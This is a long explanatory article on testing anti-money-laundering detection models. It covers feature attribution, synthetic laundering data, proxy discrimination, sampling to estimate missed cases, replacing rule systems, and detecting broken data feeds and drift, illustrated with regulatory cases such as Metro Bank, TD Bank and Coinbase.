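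Suppose a model raises 100 alerts with a threshold of 0.50. Across these alerts, cash features contribute a total of 35, features about high-risk countries 5 and the branch code 15. Dividing by 0.50 attributes 70 alerts to structuring, 10 to high-risk countries and 30 to the branch code. The total is 110 rather than 100 because most alerts score above the threshold and the method is approximate. The 30 alerts attributed to the branch code are a warning sign because it maps to no risk, and overall precision and recall would not show this.

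The association cautions that many alerts for a risk suggest good coverage only if the mapping is sound. Few alerts may just mean that the crime is rare, in which case it is better to check whether the model has any strong features for that crime. The bank can repeat the count for alerts that led to a SAR. For cases the model missed, analysts have to assign the risk by hand, because the scores are too low for the method to explain much.

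A more basic limit is that an attribution describes only the model. The 0.46 for cash means that cash raised this score by that much on average. It does not show that the cash is criminal, or even that cash is a good sign of laundering. A shortcut receives an attribution just as a real sign of risk does, and only someone who knows the business can tell them apart.

Correlated features make the shares unreliable. Suppose two features always rise and fall together, such as total cash deposited and the number of deposits at a firm that always deposits the same amount. A model that uses only the total may raise a score by 0.60. One common way of computing Shapley values fills in an unknown feature at random, and assigns all 0.60 to the total and none to the number of deposits. Another fills it in based on the features already known, and assigns 0.30 to each. Both calculations are correct, but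 neither shows which feature matters in reality. If a bank maps one of these features to structuring and the other to tax evasion, the number of alerts it counts under each risk can shift from one crime to the other even though the alerts stay the same.

Measures of explanation quality can also be uninformative. Abolfadl trained a fast method to imitate a slow one that explained payment alerts by the neighbouring payments, and the two methods' top five reasons overlapped by 90%. But in the typical case there was only one neighbouring payment to choose from, which left little room for the results to differ. Abolfadl reports this as a null result.

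### Testing with constructed laundering

A tester can also add an invented laundering pattern to a copy of the bank's data and see whether the model catches it. The pattern might be an account that collects money from 12 others and sends it on within two days. Jensen and Iosifidis's review describes a similar test by Cao and Do, who added 25 simulated laundering accounts to a set of 8,020 transactions from a Vietnamese bank. When they clustered the customers, some of the simulated accounts were easy to spot. Jensen and Iosifidis comment that much may depend on how Cao and Do simulated the accounts.

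Constructed accounts often have accidental features in common. If the tester gives them all the same opening date, the model may flag them for the date rather than the laundering pattern. To check for this, testers can insert innocent accounts made in the same way, which should not raise alerts. They can also remove the pattern, and if the score stays high, something else caused it. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) uses the AMLSim simulator for such stress tests, removing a laundering pattern or weakening one of its signs. Testers should also check the simulator's output, since *AMLgentex* (2025) reports that the patterns AMLSim generates do not always match those its user specified.

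The IBM data set that Altman and colleagues published comes from a larger simulation, AMLworld. The program creates people, companies and banks and links them through jobs, supplies and ownership. These agents pay salaries, pensions and bills at realistic intervals. The simulation does not use real transactions, but public statistics on incomes and payments guided its settings. Some agents are criminals with income from nine sources, including smuggling and extortion. They bring this money into the banking system, move it around to hide its origin and spend it. Some of the money moves in eight set patterns, such as a cycle back to the first account, and some looks like ordinary wages or purchases.

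The program tracks where all money came from, so it can label every laundering payment. If A pays B $100 of criminal money, B passes $50 to C and C passes $25 to D, all three payments count as laundering. The six published data sets each contain between 5 million and 180 million transactions, and the share that is laundering ranges from one in 1,948 to one in 807.

Altman and colleagues argue that such labels make the data better than real data in a key respect, because banks miss so much laundering. The labels do allow recall to be measured exactly, but they record where money came from rather than what an analyst could find suspicious. In the largest of the data sets with less laundering, only about a fifth of the laundering payments follow the eight patterns. Most of the rest resemble ordinary business, and a competent analyst might have no reason to escalate many of them.

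The evidence that the data are realistic is thin for laundering, which matters most. Payments per account and the mix of payment types roughly match US Federal Reserve figures. Altman and colleagues also compare the frequency of two laundering patterns with results from a study of a large Italian bank, and find nearly equal rates of about one payment in 21,000. But the Italian rate is based on 855 detected patterns and seems to assume about ten payments in each, and the study may have missed some patterns. Even a perfect match would show only that the patterns are as common as in real data, not that they look the same.

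One of their experiments shows how little a good test score can guarantee even inside a single simulation. They trained models on data with more laundering and used them unchanged on data with less. They measured performance with the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here in percent. For the medium-sized data sets:

| Model | F1, data with more laundering | F1, reused on data with less |
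|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 65.7 | 30.3 |
| PNA (neural network on the payment graph) | 59.7 | 36.6 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 59.5 | 32.5 |

The best model on the first test became the worst on the second. Some decline was inevitable, because the same number of false alarms lowers the score more when there are fewer real cases. The different rate of laundering may explain part of the change in ranking too. All three reused models still did better than the same kinds of model trained directly on the data with less laundering. On the small data sets, however, all three scored almost exactly zero. A tester who had tried only the medium data would have concluded that the models transfer well.

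Other generators have different weaknesses. The SynthAML data set, with over 16 million transactions and 20,000 alerts, comes from a statistical model fitted to records of Spar Nord, a Danish bank. Van den Beukel, Rožanec and Varbanescu (2026), in *Tide*, object that it covers only one institution's view and cannot represent complex cross-border flows. Their own generator, Tide, adds control over payment timing. But they also adjusted the difficulty by running detection models on trial versions of the data, and could hide the patterns better if PR-AUC exceeded 0.90. The best models reach a PR-AUC of 0.78 on one of Tide's data sets and 0.85 on the other. Such scores can help to compare models, but they partly reflect how hard the designers chose to make the task.

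Success on synthetic patterns shows that a model can learn those patterns from the features it has, but not that real launderers use them. Precision on synthetic data doesn't carry over to real data either, because it depends on how many real customers innocently resemble the pattern. Altman and colleagues warn that performance may not translate one-to-one to real data. Failure is more informative, because if a model misses a simple, correctly built pattern that the bank claims to cover, the claim is wrong even if the data has other faults.

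Simulations can also imitate the faults of bank labels. In Abolfadl's simulation, a criminal payment gets a label only if a simulated set of old rules flags it and a simulated investigator agrees. Only 14.5% of the 2,995 criminal payments got one. A researcher can then compare a model's recall on the labelled criminal payments with its recall on all of them, which no real bank can do.

### Nationality and its proxies

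Some shortcuts harm particular groups of customers because the model relies on a proxy, a feature that stands in for a characteristic such as nationality or ethnicity. A surname, a birthplace or regular transfers to one country can each be a proxy. Using a model that gives people higher risk scores for such a feature may be illegal. The model is probably also detecting the wrong thing, since few people of any nationality launder money.

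The Dutch Banking Association suggests comparing groups by their share of alerts and by their rate of false alarms. Suppose that customers born abroad make up 10% of the customers in the running example and draw 25% of its 5,000 alerts:

| | Customers | Alerts | Worth investigating | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | 100,000 | 1,250 | 50 | 4.0% |
| Born in the country | 900,000 | 3,750 | 550 | 14.7% |

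The difference in alerts alone could have an innocent explanation, but the difference in precision is harder to justify. Alerts on customers born abroad are far less likely to merit escalation, so the model seems to give too much weight to whatever distinguishes them. This comparison is reliable only if analysts apply the same standard to both groups. If they escalate customers born abroad on weaker evidence, precision will look equal and hide the model's fault.

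Deleting nationality from the features does not solve the problem if proxies for it remain. Testers can check for invariance by replacing a surname with one that sounds different and resembles nothing on a sanctions list. The score should not change, because a foreign-sounding name is no reason to raise it unless the name resembles a listed one. Developers can also train a second model to predict the customer's group and penalize the first model whenever the second succeeds. Both this method and the group comparison require data on each customer's group. EU data protection law generally prohibits processing such data when it reveals ethnicity, although the anti-money laundering rules that apply from July 2027 permit it under strict safeguards.

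There are documented complaints about nationality and names in bank checks, but the public evidence does not show that a machine-learning model caused them. In the clearest case, from Ireland, a bank stated that it had rated a customer as high risk because of his Iranian nationality, according to the Workplace Relations Commission's *Adjudication Officer Decision/Recommendation*. Iran Times (2018) reports that, in what appears to be the same dispute, the adjudication officer found race discrimination against two customers and held that the bank had other ways to counter laundering. The bank had applied a policy, and nothing suggests that an algorithm had learned it.

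The Dutch cases are similar. PrivacyWeb describes a woman whose payments the bank ING blocked several times when her husband's name, which does not sound Dutch, appeared in the description. DutchNews.nl's *ING apologises for discriminatory impact of anti-fraud checks* (2025) reports that ING apologised for how it questioned customers during money-laundering checks. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2026) found indications of discrimination in the country's overall approach to money laundering. The Dutch central bank, DNB (not the Norwegian bank DNB), surveyed 25 banks and found that their measures against discrimination varied widely in how specific they were.

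Banks reply that the law obliges them to scrutinize certain countries more closely. In NL Times' *Ethnically diverse clients face more checks at Dutch banks*, the chair of the Dutch Banking Association says that the European Commission and the Financial Action Task Force draw up the lists of high-risk countries, and that the checks take no account of ethnicity. In the same article, the Dutch national coordinator against discrimination responds that unintended discrimination is still discrimination. Testers can usefully distinguish a payment to a listed country, which the bank must examine, from a customer's origin, which a model can infer from such payments and then use to assess everything else the customer does.

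Jensen and Iosifidis describe a model by Rocha-Salazar in which experts assigned risk scores to clients' nationalities before training, so the shortcut came from its designers, not from the training data. Models trained on past SARs could learn the same shortcut less visibly. If analysts questioned customers with foreign names more often and so reported more of them, a model could reproduce the difference from surnames or transfers, even without a nationality field.

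## Estimating the cases a model misses

A model that relies on a shortcut raises false alarms and misses real cases. Analysts find the false alarms when they review alerts, so in the running example the bank can calculate the model's precision, 12%, from their reviews. To calculate recall, the bank also needs to know how many of the 995,000 customers who drew no alert were worth investigating, and nobody reviews those customers' files.

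Banks usually estimate what a model misses by investigating a sample of customers who score under the alert threshold, which is called below-the-line sampling. They can also investigate a sample of those who score over it, called above-the-line sampling. This adds little for a live model, whose alerts analysts review anyway, but it helps with a model on trial. If analysts investigate 500 of a trial model's 5,000 alerts and find 60 worthwhile, the model's precision is about 12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 15%. The Dutch Banking Association considers this especially useful for models aimed at new kinds of crime, for which banks have no reliable past labels.

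*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), a paper on document searches, uses samples from both sides of the line. If A is the number of worthy cases above the line and M the number below it,

recall = A / (A + M).

The bank in the example knows that A is 600. It has to estimate M, which is really 400.

### What it means to find nothing

Suppose analysts investigate 1,000 customers drawn at random from the 995,000. They should expect to find 0.4 missed cases, and the chance of finding none is

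(1 − 400 / 995,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.67.

About two times in three, the sample contains no missed cases, and someone may then tell the board, without sufficient evidence, that the model misses nothing.

The tester needs to know how many cases the model could have missed without making this result surprising. If a share p of the unalerted customers is worthy, the chance of finding none in 1,000 is (1 − p)^1,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 / 1,000, so this is the 95% upper bound. Among 995,000 customers, that would be 2,985 missed cases, and recall could be as low as 600 / 3,585, or 17%. Some testers use a stricter bound. *Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models* (Vis, 2022), a master's thesis with supervisors from the Dutch bank Rabobank, uses the Clopper-Pearson method, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. With that method, the upper bound here would be 3.7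 / 1,000 and the lowest plausible recall would be 14%.

Finding one missed case is hardly better, because that single file would raise the estimate to 995 missed cases and lower estimated recall to 38%. To estimate the number of missed cases to within about a quarter, analysts would have to find about 60 of them, which takes about 150,000 reviews. Vis assumes that a review takes at least ten minutes, so the work would take at least 25,000 hours. This helps explain why the Dutch Banking Association calls simple random sampling impractical for alert-generating models.

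### Looking just under the threshold

Because of this association, missed cases should be more common among customers who score just below the threshold, which is a reason to sample from that group. If the 10,000 highest-scoring customers without alerts in the running example include 150 of the missed cases, a random sample of 1,000 of those customers should contain about 15. Finding 15 would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.8% to 2.5% for the share of missed cases, or between 80 and 250 cases among the 10,000 customers.

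This is a good test of the threshold. Lowering it to include the band would add 10,000 reviews and find 150 more cases, or about 67 reviews per case, and the bank can decide whether the additional cases justify the work.

Sampling only this band overestimates recall. If the bank counts only the missed cases in the band, it gets 600 / 750 = 80%, but the true figure is 60% because another 250 missed cases lie below it. The interval around the estimate, 71% to 88%, excludes the true figure, and a larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

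The best-known published results come from U.S. Bank, which ran this test and disliked what it found. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how the bank limited the number of alerts its monitoring software could raise. The US Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) explains that, under this cap, a customer with a high risk score might not trigger an alert because other customers scored higher. The software used scores and fixed rules, but capping a learned model's alerts would cause the same problem.

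From 2007, the bank's staff reviewed samples of the activity just below these limits. In November 2011, they concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions they had reviewed over the previous year led to a SAR. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012 and kept the caps, which allowed it to manage with about 30 investigators.

The bank also had a rule that stopped certain queries from generating a new alert on an account within 90 days of the last one, even if the last one had led to a SAR. A limited review of three queries in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts. A look-back, which mostly covered six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, led to 1,528 late SARs on more than $318 million of suspicious activity that the bank had missed because the rule suppressed the alerts.

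None of these figures is a recall rate. The 50% describes activity close to the limits, and the look-back covered only part of the period. They are still strong evidence that the limits were far too tight. FinCEN set the penalty at $185 million for this and other failings, and later penalised one of the bank's officials personally. According to FinCEN, subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps.

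### Sampling every score band

To estimate recall without the bias, the bank has to give every unalerted customer some known chance of selection, including those with the lowest scores. It can still choose more customers from the bands where it expects to find more cases. This is stratified sampling. If band h contains N customers, and analysts find k worthy cases among the n they review, then the band holds an estimated N × k / n cases, and

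M ≈ Σ N_h × k_h / n_h.

Each case found stands for N / n customers like it. A plan for the running example might look like this:

| Score band | Customers | Missed cases | Reviewed | Typical finds | Each counts as | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just under the threshold | 10,000 | 150 | 1,000 | 15 | 10 | 150 |
| Middle | 100,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| Bottom | 885,000 | 50 | 3,000 | 0 | 295 | 0 |
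| Total | 995,000 | 400 | 6,000 | 19 | | 350 |

The typical result puts recall at 600 / 950 = 63%, close to the true 60%. About one such sample in six will include a case from the bottom band. That single case counts as 295, and with the other bands unchanged it would bring estimated recall down to 48%. Over many repetitions the estimates of M average out at 400, which is what it means to say that the method is unbiased. (Recall itself keeps a slight bias, as *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* points out, because it is a ratio.)

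An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. When the 3,000 reviews in the bottom band find no cases, the upper bound on the rate there is still one in 1,000, or 885 cases. Even if the other two bands are exactly as estimated, recall could be as low as 33%. The bank should report that figure alongside the 63%.

The 6,000 reviews take 1,000 hours at ten minutes each, more than half a year's work for one analyst. A simple random sample would need about 15,000 reviews, or 2,500 hours, to be equally precise. The saving of about 1,500 hours is smaller than one might hope because counting even a few cases hidden among 885,000 customers takes many reviews.

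A model's own scores can be used to plan a test of that model without making the test circular, because the scores only determine which cases people review, and the reviewers judge those cases themselves. Bad scores make the estimate less precise but can't bias it. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) makes this argument in proposing the same method for estimating how much forbidden content online platforms miss.

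Experiments in other fields support the method. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested it on a model that picks out paragraphs about wages in a central bank's notes on its talks with firms. The researchers simulated drawing 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands, weighted the results, and repeated this 1,000 times. Random and stratified sampling both matched the true recall of 0.95 on average, but stratified sampling reduced the spread of the estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. A bank testing a compliance model may not see the same gain, because the cases it is looking for are far rarer than paragraphs about wages.

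Recall estimated from a stratified sample can be misleading if the records aren't weighted. *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data* (2023) drew 500 stratified samples of 10,000 records from a population of 116,761 and compared recall in each sample with recall in the whole population. Weighted estimates were generally more accurate than unweighted ones, especially at commonly used thresholds.

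Vis gives a formula for recall that takes equally large samples from above and below the threshold and divides the worthy cases found above it by all the worthy cases found. This is correct only if as many transactions lie above the threshold as below it, and in transaction monitoring the error can be very large. In the running example, 12% of the customers above the threshold and 0.04% of those below it are worthy, so the formula would give 12 / 12.04, or 99.7%. Most of the thesis relies on another measure, the share of missed cases among everything below the threshold, which doesn't have this fault. But a bank would have to set its tolerance for that share very low. Vis uses 20% as an example, for narrow rules where suspicious transactions are common. A customer-wide model that never raised an alert would easily meet that tolerance, because its share would be 0.1%.

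### Extending the score curve

Score-curve extrapolation lets a bank estimate recall without thousands of extra reviews. The bank plots how the share of worthy cases among its alerts falls as scores fall, fits a curve, and extends it below the threshold. It then multiplies the predicted share at each of these lower scores by the number of customers with that score, and adds up the results to estimate how many worthy cases the model missed.

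The curve below the line is a guess, and the alerts may not constrain it much. Suppose the bank knows that its 1,000 highest-scoring customers include 300 worthy cases and its 5,000 highest-scoring customers include 600. Three simple curves pass exactly through both points:

| As the bank works down the ranking | Missed cases in the next 10,000 | Missed cases in total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
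| Finds level off quickly | 23 | 23 | 96% |
| Each fivefold increase in customers adds 300 cases | 205 | 988 | 38% |
| Each fivefold increase in customers doubles the cases | 363 | 5,277 | 10% |
| Truth in the running example | 150 | 400 | 60% |

A below-the-line sample helps to choose between the curves. The sample of 1,000 implied between 80 and 250 cases in the next 10,000 customers, which rules out the first and third curves. The second curve fits the sample but is still wrong by 22 percentage points, because the sample does not include customers further down.

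If the scores were true probabilities, 2% of the customers who score 0.02 would be worthy, and the bank could estimate the number of missed cases by adding up the scores of all the unalerted customers, without fitting a curve. But *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), a paper on measuring performance for rare categories, warns that many neural networks do not produce true probabilities, particularly when the category is rare. In the running example, 375 of the 400 missed cases also use no cash. Their scores are low because the bank seldom reported people like them, so a curve fitted to the scores cannot show how many there are.

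The Dutch Banking Association calls extrapolation promising but says that it introduces assumptions and needs more work. That assessment seems too favorable for extrapolation based on alerts alone. If the bank samples cases from several score bands, it can use extrapolation to fill the gaps between them and check the fitted curve against a band it left out of the fit.

### What a short review can find

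All these calculations assume that an analyst's verdict on a sampled customer is correct. But analysts often give sampled cases only a short review, without contacting the customer, so the recall formula combines the results of full investigations above the line with those of short reviews below it.

Short reviews can make the estimate of missed cases too low or too high. A restaurant's cash deposits, for example, may look normal until someone checks the till records. If short reviews recognise only two in three of the cases that deserve escalation, the bank will estimate 267 missed cases instead of 400, and a recall of 69%. Short reviews may also escalate ordinary customers, such as someone whose large transfer from abroad is an inheritance. Ordinary customers far outnumber missed cases, so if reviewers wrongly escalate just one in 1,000 of them, the estimate grows by about 995 false cases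 and recall appears to be 30%.

Wrong escalations are easy to correct. With that error rate, the 6,000 reviews in the stratified plan would produce about 19 real cases and six false ones, and analysts could investigate all 25 in full. Cases that the short review wrongly clears are harder to find, because the bank would also have to investigate a random sample of the cleared files in full and weight the results. Mixing sampled files with ordinary alerts also helps, since an analyst who knows that a file scored below the alert threshold may expect it to be innocent.

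### Replacing an old system

Estimates of missed cases are most contentious when a bank wants to replace its rules with a model. Some people in the bank, or its supervisor, may insist that the model catch every case the rules caught, a standard known as "no SAR left behind". They may also ask for a parallel run, in which both systems operate for some months and analysts handle the alerts from each.

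The Dutch Banking Association rejects the first demand and says the second should not be the default. It argues that every detection system misses some cases, so the new one will miss some that the old one found. The association asks for a net improvement, which could be more SARs in total, fewer false alarms, or fewer missed cases for the same effort. To avoid a long parallel run, everyone involved should agree beforehand on what evidence would be enough.

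The running example supports the banks' position. The old rules caught 420 worthy cases. The new model catches 600, including 385 of the 420, so it misses 35 cases that the rules caught and catches 215 that they missed. A bank that refused to lose any cases would have to reject the model or keep the rules running beside it. If 98% of the rules' alerts were false, as in the older estimate that Jensen and Iosifidis repeat, the rules produced about 21,000 alerts to catch the 420 cases. Reviewing all of those alerts to keep the 35 cases would take 600 reviews per case. The same analysts could instead review the 15,000 files just under the new model's threshold and find 200 cases, which is 75 reviews per case.

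But the 35 lost cases are more certain than the 215 gains. The lost cases are SARs already filed on named customers, while the gains are only alerts on customers nobody has investigated yet. A total can also hide the loss of cases involving one kind of crime. The rules had caught 20 non-cash cases, and 15 of them are among the 35 lost. If those 15 were the bank's only leads on terrorist financing, few people would give them up to catch 215 more tax evaders. The association partly accepts this point, since it asks banks to check that no single risk makes up too much of what the model misses.

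The law is also a reason for caution. US banks must report transactions over a certain amount when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect a crime. According to the US Department of Justice, each failure to file can carry a separate penalty of $25,000, or the amount of the transactions up to $100,000, and each missing report deprives investigators of information they could have used. Filing other reports instead does not reduce the penalty. A bank that switches off a rule it knows catches suspicious transactions will struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the missed reports.

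However, those penalties apply to wilful violations, which include recklessness and wilful blindness. The U.S. Bank case fits that description because the bank's own tests kept finding suspicious activity below the limits, and it ended the tests. The case suggests that a bank changing systems should find out which SARs it is losing and act if they form a pattern, not that it must never lose one. "No SAR left behind" is therefore a bad pass mark, but the lost SARs are worth investigating, which would take a few weeks for 35 cases.

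The case for a parallel run is stronger because a test on past data shows exactly which known cases the model misses, but not which new ones it finds, since nobody has investigated its extra alerts. McKinsey's article *The fight against money laundering* suggests running old and new scenarios side by side during a pilot to build confidence. It also reports that one institution improved its identification of suspicious activity by up to 40% after replacing its rules with machine learning. The article doesn't name the institution or explain how anyone measured the improvement, and a bank's board should not accept an unexplained figure like this from its own developers either.

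A parallel run would supply the missing verdicts, but it would mean working through the old system's false alarms for longer. It would also show whether the new model receives the right data in live use. Only below-the-line sampling, however, can find any of the 365 worthy cases that both systems miss.

Most banks could get the verdicts with less work than a full parallel run. Analysts can use the full procedure to investigate a few hundred of the alerts that only the new model raises on recent data, then compare them with the cases that only the rules caught. To check the data feed, the bank can run the new model live for a few weeks without sending its alerts to anyone. If it can do neither, it is reasonable to demand a full parallel run, because the bank would otherwise be giving up a system with known results for one whose gains nobody has verified.

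## Changes after launch: broken data and drift

A recall estimate describes how a model performed on the customers and payments of one period. After launch, the model stays the same while its surroundings change. Suppose the model in the running example finds 600 worthy cases in its first year and 480 in its second. At least three causes could explain the drop.

Payment records may be missing or arrive with wrong or empty fields (broken data). The distribution of the inputs, P(x), may change (data drift), for example because fewer customers use cash. Or the chance that a customer with given features deserves investigation, P(worthy | x), may change (concept drift). For example, if launderers switch from cash to instant transfers, heavy cash use becomes a weaker sign of laundering and frequent instant transfers become a stronger one.

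Usage varies. Baptista (2025), in *Money Laundering and Fraud detection under concept drift*, a master's thesis that reviews the research, describes concept drift as a change over time in the statistical properties of financial crime data, which covers data drift too. The Dutch Banking Association writes of "model drift" when performance gradually declines. The narrower terms are useful because the causes call for different repairs:

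| | Alerts | Worthy alerts | Precision | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 5,000 | 600 | 12% | 400 |
| Broken data: the payments of one customer in five never arrive | 4,000 | 480 | 12% | 520 |
| Data drift: the bank sells some branches, and a fifth of the customers who would have drawn alerts leave | 4,000 | 480 | 12% | 400 |
| Concept drift: 120 launderers whom the model used to catch switch to payments that look ordinary | 4,880 | 480 | 9.8% | 520 |

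After the branch sale, the model works as well as before, and retraining it would achieve little. In the other two cases, the bank misses 120 more launderers than before. The fall in precision reveals the concept drift, but the broken feed and the branch sale differ only in the last column, which the bank cannot observe. To tell those two apart, the bank has to check the data itself, and it should do so before anyone changes the model.

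### Payments that never reach the model

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Metro Bank, a British retail bank, describes such a fault. Metro started automated monitoring in June 2016. When a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, an error in the extraction program left the account's record out of the data feed. The monitoring system rejected payments that had no account record, so it missed all payments from that account until the record next changed. Over about three years, 46.5 million payments worth £31.5 billion, from some 166,000 accounts, went unmonitored. The bank discovered the error in April 2019 while testing an upgrade to a different system.

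Counting all faults, Metro failed to monitor about 6% of its transactions. A later review produced 153 new SARs. The bank had already filed 1,403 SARs on customers in that review, so it had evidently noticed many of them some other way. But many of the unmonitored payments came from accounts that customers used on the day they opened them, so the 6% was not a random sample, and no statistic computed on the other 94% could describe it.

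In December 2020 Metro introduced a daily check that the number of records sent equals the number accepted plus the number rejected, with an email alert for any mismatch. Every bank should have this check, but it also needs to monitor the number of rejections, because the totals match even when the system rejects every record. Metro's staff reviewed rejected payments only intermittently, and for over four years a large number of internal transactions, which needed no monitoring, obscured how many customer payments were among the rejections.

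A labelling change can make a monitoring tool miss transactions, just as a missing file can. UBS Financial Services, an American brokerage, introduced a monitoring tool in February 2021. According to FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, an incomplete data file and a labelling change left about 33% of foreign-currency wires in retail accounts out of the tool. The firm had paid a penalty in 2018 over its monitoring of such wires and had promised to fix the problem promptly. FinCEN found that the firm then failed to appropriately monitor over 50,000 of these wires, worth more than $10 billion. The firm admitted the facts set out in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026).

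The Central Bank of Ireland's *The Central Bank takes enforcement action against Coinbase Europe Limited* (2025) reports that configuration faults at the crypto exchange left 30.4 million transactions without proper monitoring, 31% of the total over 12 months. According to the company, as reported by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, three coding errors kept five of its 21 monitoring scenarios from fully screening all transactions. Counting records would probably not have exposed this, but testers can look for such faults by sending invented transactions through the live system, at least one for each scenario, and checking that the expected alerts appear. Coinbase took almost three years to rescreen the affected transactions, and then filed 2,708 late reports. It stresses that nobody can say whether those transactions resulted in crime.

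The U.S. Department of Justice says that TD Bank in the United States intentionally excluded most kinds of payment from automated monitoring, which left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. The excluded payments included domestic transfers over the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries American salaries and bill payments.

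FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) explains how this stayed hidden. TD's own coverage report for 2017 correctly stated that nothing monitored domestic ACH. Later reports listed ACH as covered, although the system monitored only international transfers, a small part of the total. The bank never tested which payment types the system covered. Such a test would start from the bank's ledger, list every payment type with its volume, and trace a sample of each into the monitoring system. When TD compared its old system with a planned replacement in 2023 and 2024, one presentation put the difference in coverage at $220 billion of transactions a month. TD admitted the facts in its plea agreements and neither admitted nor denied the rest of the order.

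The settlement that the payment firm Wise US signed in July 2025 is much less informative. The State Money Transmission Regulators' *Consent Order* mentions "transaction monitoring data integrity issues" without describing them, and Wise paid $4.2 million without admitting wrongdoing, so the settlement is not evidence of any particular fault. The order does require an independent party to test Wise's transaction data every quarter.

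TD and Coinbase used fixed scenarios, but a learned model depends on the same data feeds, and its failures can be harder to notice. A rule that needs a country code stops raising alerts when the code disappears, whereas many models replace the missing value with a default and continue to produce plausible scores.

### The population stability index

Banks often look for data drift with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the distribution of a feature or score today with its distribution at launch. The developer divides the scores into bands. If e is the share of customers in a band at launch and a is the share now, then

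PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a / e).

No band can contribute a negative amount, because a − e and ln(a / e) always have the same sign. Suppose customers move up the score bands as follows:

| Score band | Share at launch (e) | Share now (a) | (a − e) ln(a / e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.015 |
| Middle | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.011 |
| High | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.020 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.047 |

Under a credit-scoring convention, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action and one above 0.25 indicates a large change. This result passes, even though the high band has grown by half. If every customer in that band triggered an alert, the analysts would have 50% more work.

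PSI detects some data faults well. If the share of payments without a country code rises from 1% to 31%, the PSI for that field is about 1.1, far above any usual limit. But because PSI compares only shares, it stays near zero if half of all payments vanish at random. It also depends on sample size. With B bands and samples of n and m customers, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m) when nothing has changed. For ten bands and two samples of 200, that is 0.09, so a small business line would often breach a limit of 0.1 by chance. The Dutch Banking Association sensibly leaves the limit to each bank and wants banks to investigate a breach before drawing conclusions from it.

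A worse defect of PSI is that it can stay almost unchanged when a model stops detecting a rare target. Suppose a bank has a million customers, of whom 1,000 are worthy. All 1,000 are in the high band, where every customer draws an alert. If they all change their behaviour and move to the low band, where they draw no alerts, recall drops from 100% to zero. But the high band's share of customers falls only from 0.100 to 0.099 and the low band's rises only from 0.700 to 0.701, so PSI is about 0.00001.

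Narrower bands hardly help. In the running example, alerts go to the top 0.5% of customers. If that share fell to 0.005%, so that 99% of the alerts disappeared, a PSI with one band above the threshold and one below it would still be only 0.023. A count of alerts would reveal the drop at once. A low PSI therefore shows that the customers as a whole look much as they did before, but it gives almost no information about the few the bank is trying to find.

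### Tests that use outcomes

To detect concept drift, a bank needs to know how cases turned out. Precision is the easiest measure based on outcomes to obtain. In the PSI example, it would drop to zero, which the bank would certainly notice.

Smaller declines in precision take time to confirm. The bank in the running example gets about 417 alerts a month, of which 50 should be worthy. If only 38 are, precision has dropped from 12% to 9% that month, but a month that bad happens by chance about once every two years. If precision stays at 9% for a quarter, analysts will find about 113 worthy cases instead of the expected 150, a shortfall that almost never happens by chance.

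A gradual decline is harder to catch this way. If precision settles at 10.5%, the bank loses about six worthy cases a month, too few to distinguish from normal variation. A cumulative sum chart adds up the monthly shortfalls. After a year, the total is about 75 cases, over three times the typical chance variation of 23. The chart doesn't show the cause. To find it, developers can compare the share of worthy cases within each score band. Under pure data drift, the bands gain or lose customers but the share of worthy cases among similar customers stays the same, whereas concept drift changes that share.

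All these tests cover only customers who triggered alerts. Suppose 300 new launderers use a method absent from the model's training data, and none of them triggers an alert. Precision stays at 12% and the cumulative sum stays flat, but recall falls from 60% to 46%. Only samples of customers who scored below the alert threshold, or information from outside the bank, could reveal the drop.

Late labels slow all these tests. An American bank generally has 30 calendar days to file a SAR after it detects the relevant facts, and it may detect them long after the payment. In 2018, according to FinCEN, TD Bank had a backlog of over 70,000 alerts and handled fewer than 60% within its own time limits.

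The delay also distorts the figures, because innocent cases usually close faster. Suppose analysts finish 80% of ordinary alerts within a month but only 30% of worthy ones. After a month, they will have closed 294 ordinary cases and 15 worthy ones from September's 417 alerts. Precision appears to be 4.9%, and the bank may start retraining a sound model. It should compare alerts of the same age, such as September's and June's, each after 90 days. If the bank collects a quarter's worth of alerts and then waits 90 days, it needs about six months to confirm a real decline.

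Some labels arrive much later still. The reports that Coinbase filed after its second screening concerned transactions from 2021 and 2022. A model trained in the meantime would have treated those transactions as innocent.

### How much drift there is

The standard demonstration of drift in laundering data comes from Bitcoin. In *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, Weber and colleagues (2019) published 203,769 transactions from Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments. The data fall into 49 time steps about two weeks apart. About 2% of the transactions are labeled illicit, 21% are labeled licit, and the rest are unlabeled. The researchers trained models on the first 34 steps and tested them on the last 15. The best model, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached an F1 score of about 0.79 for illicit transactions over the whole test period.

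At step 43 a dark market, a website for illegal goods, shut down, and all the models performed poorly from then on. Even when the researchers retrained the random forest after every test step, assuming the true labels were available immediately, it couldn't reliably find the new illicit transactions.

Part of the fall in F1 may come from labelled illicit transactions becoming much rarer after the closure, which lowers F1 even if the model is no worse. The retraining result is more instructive, because no bank gets labels that fast. It suggests that prompt, correct labels help little when there are only a handful of examples to learn from.

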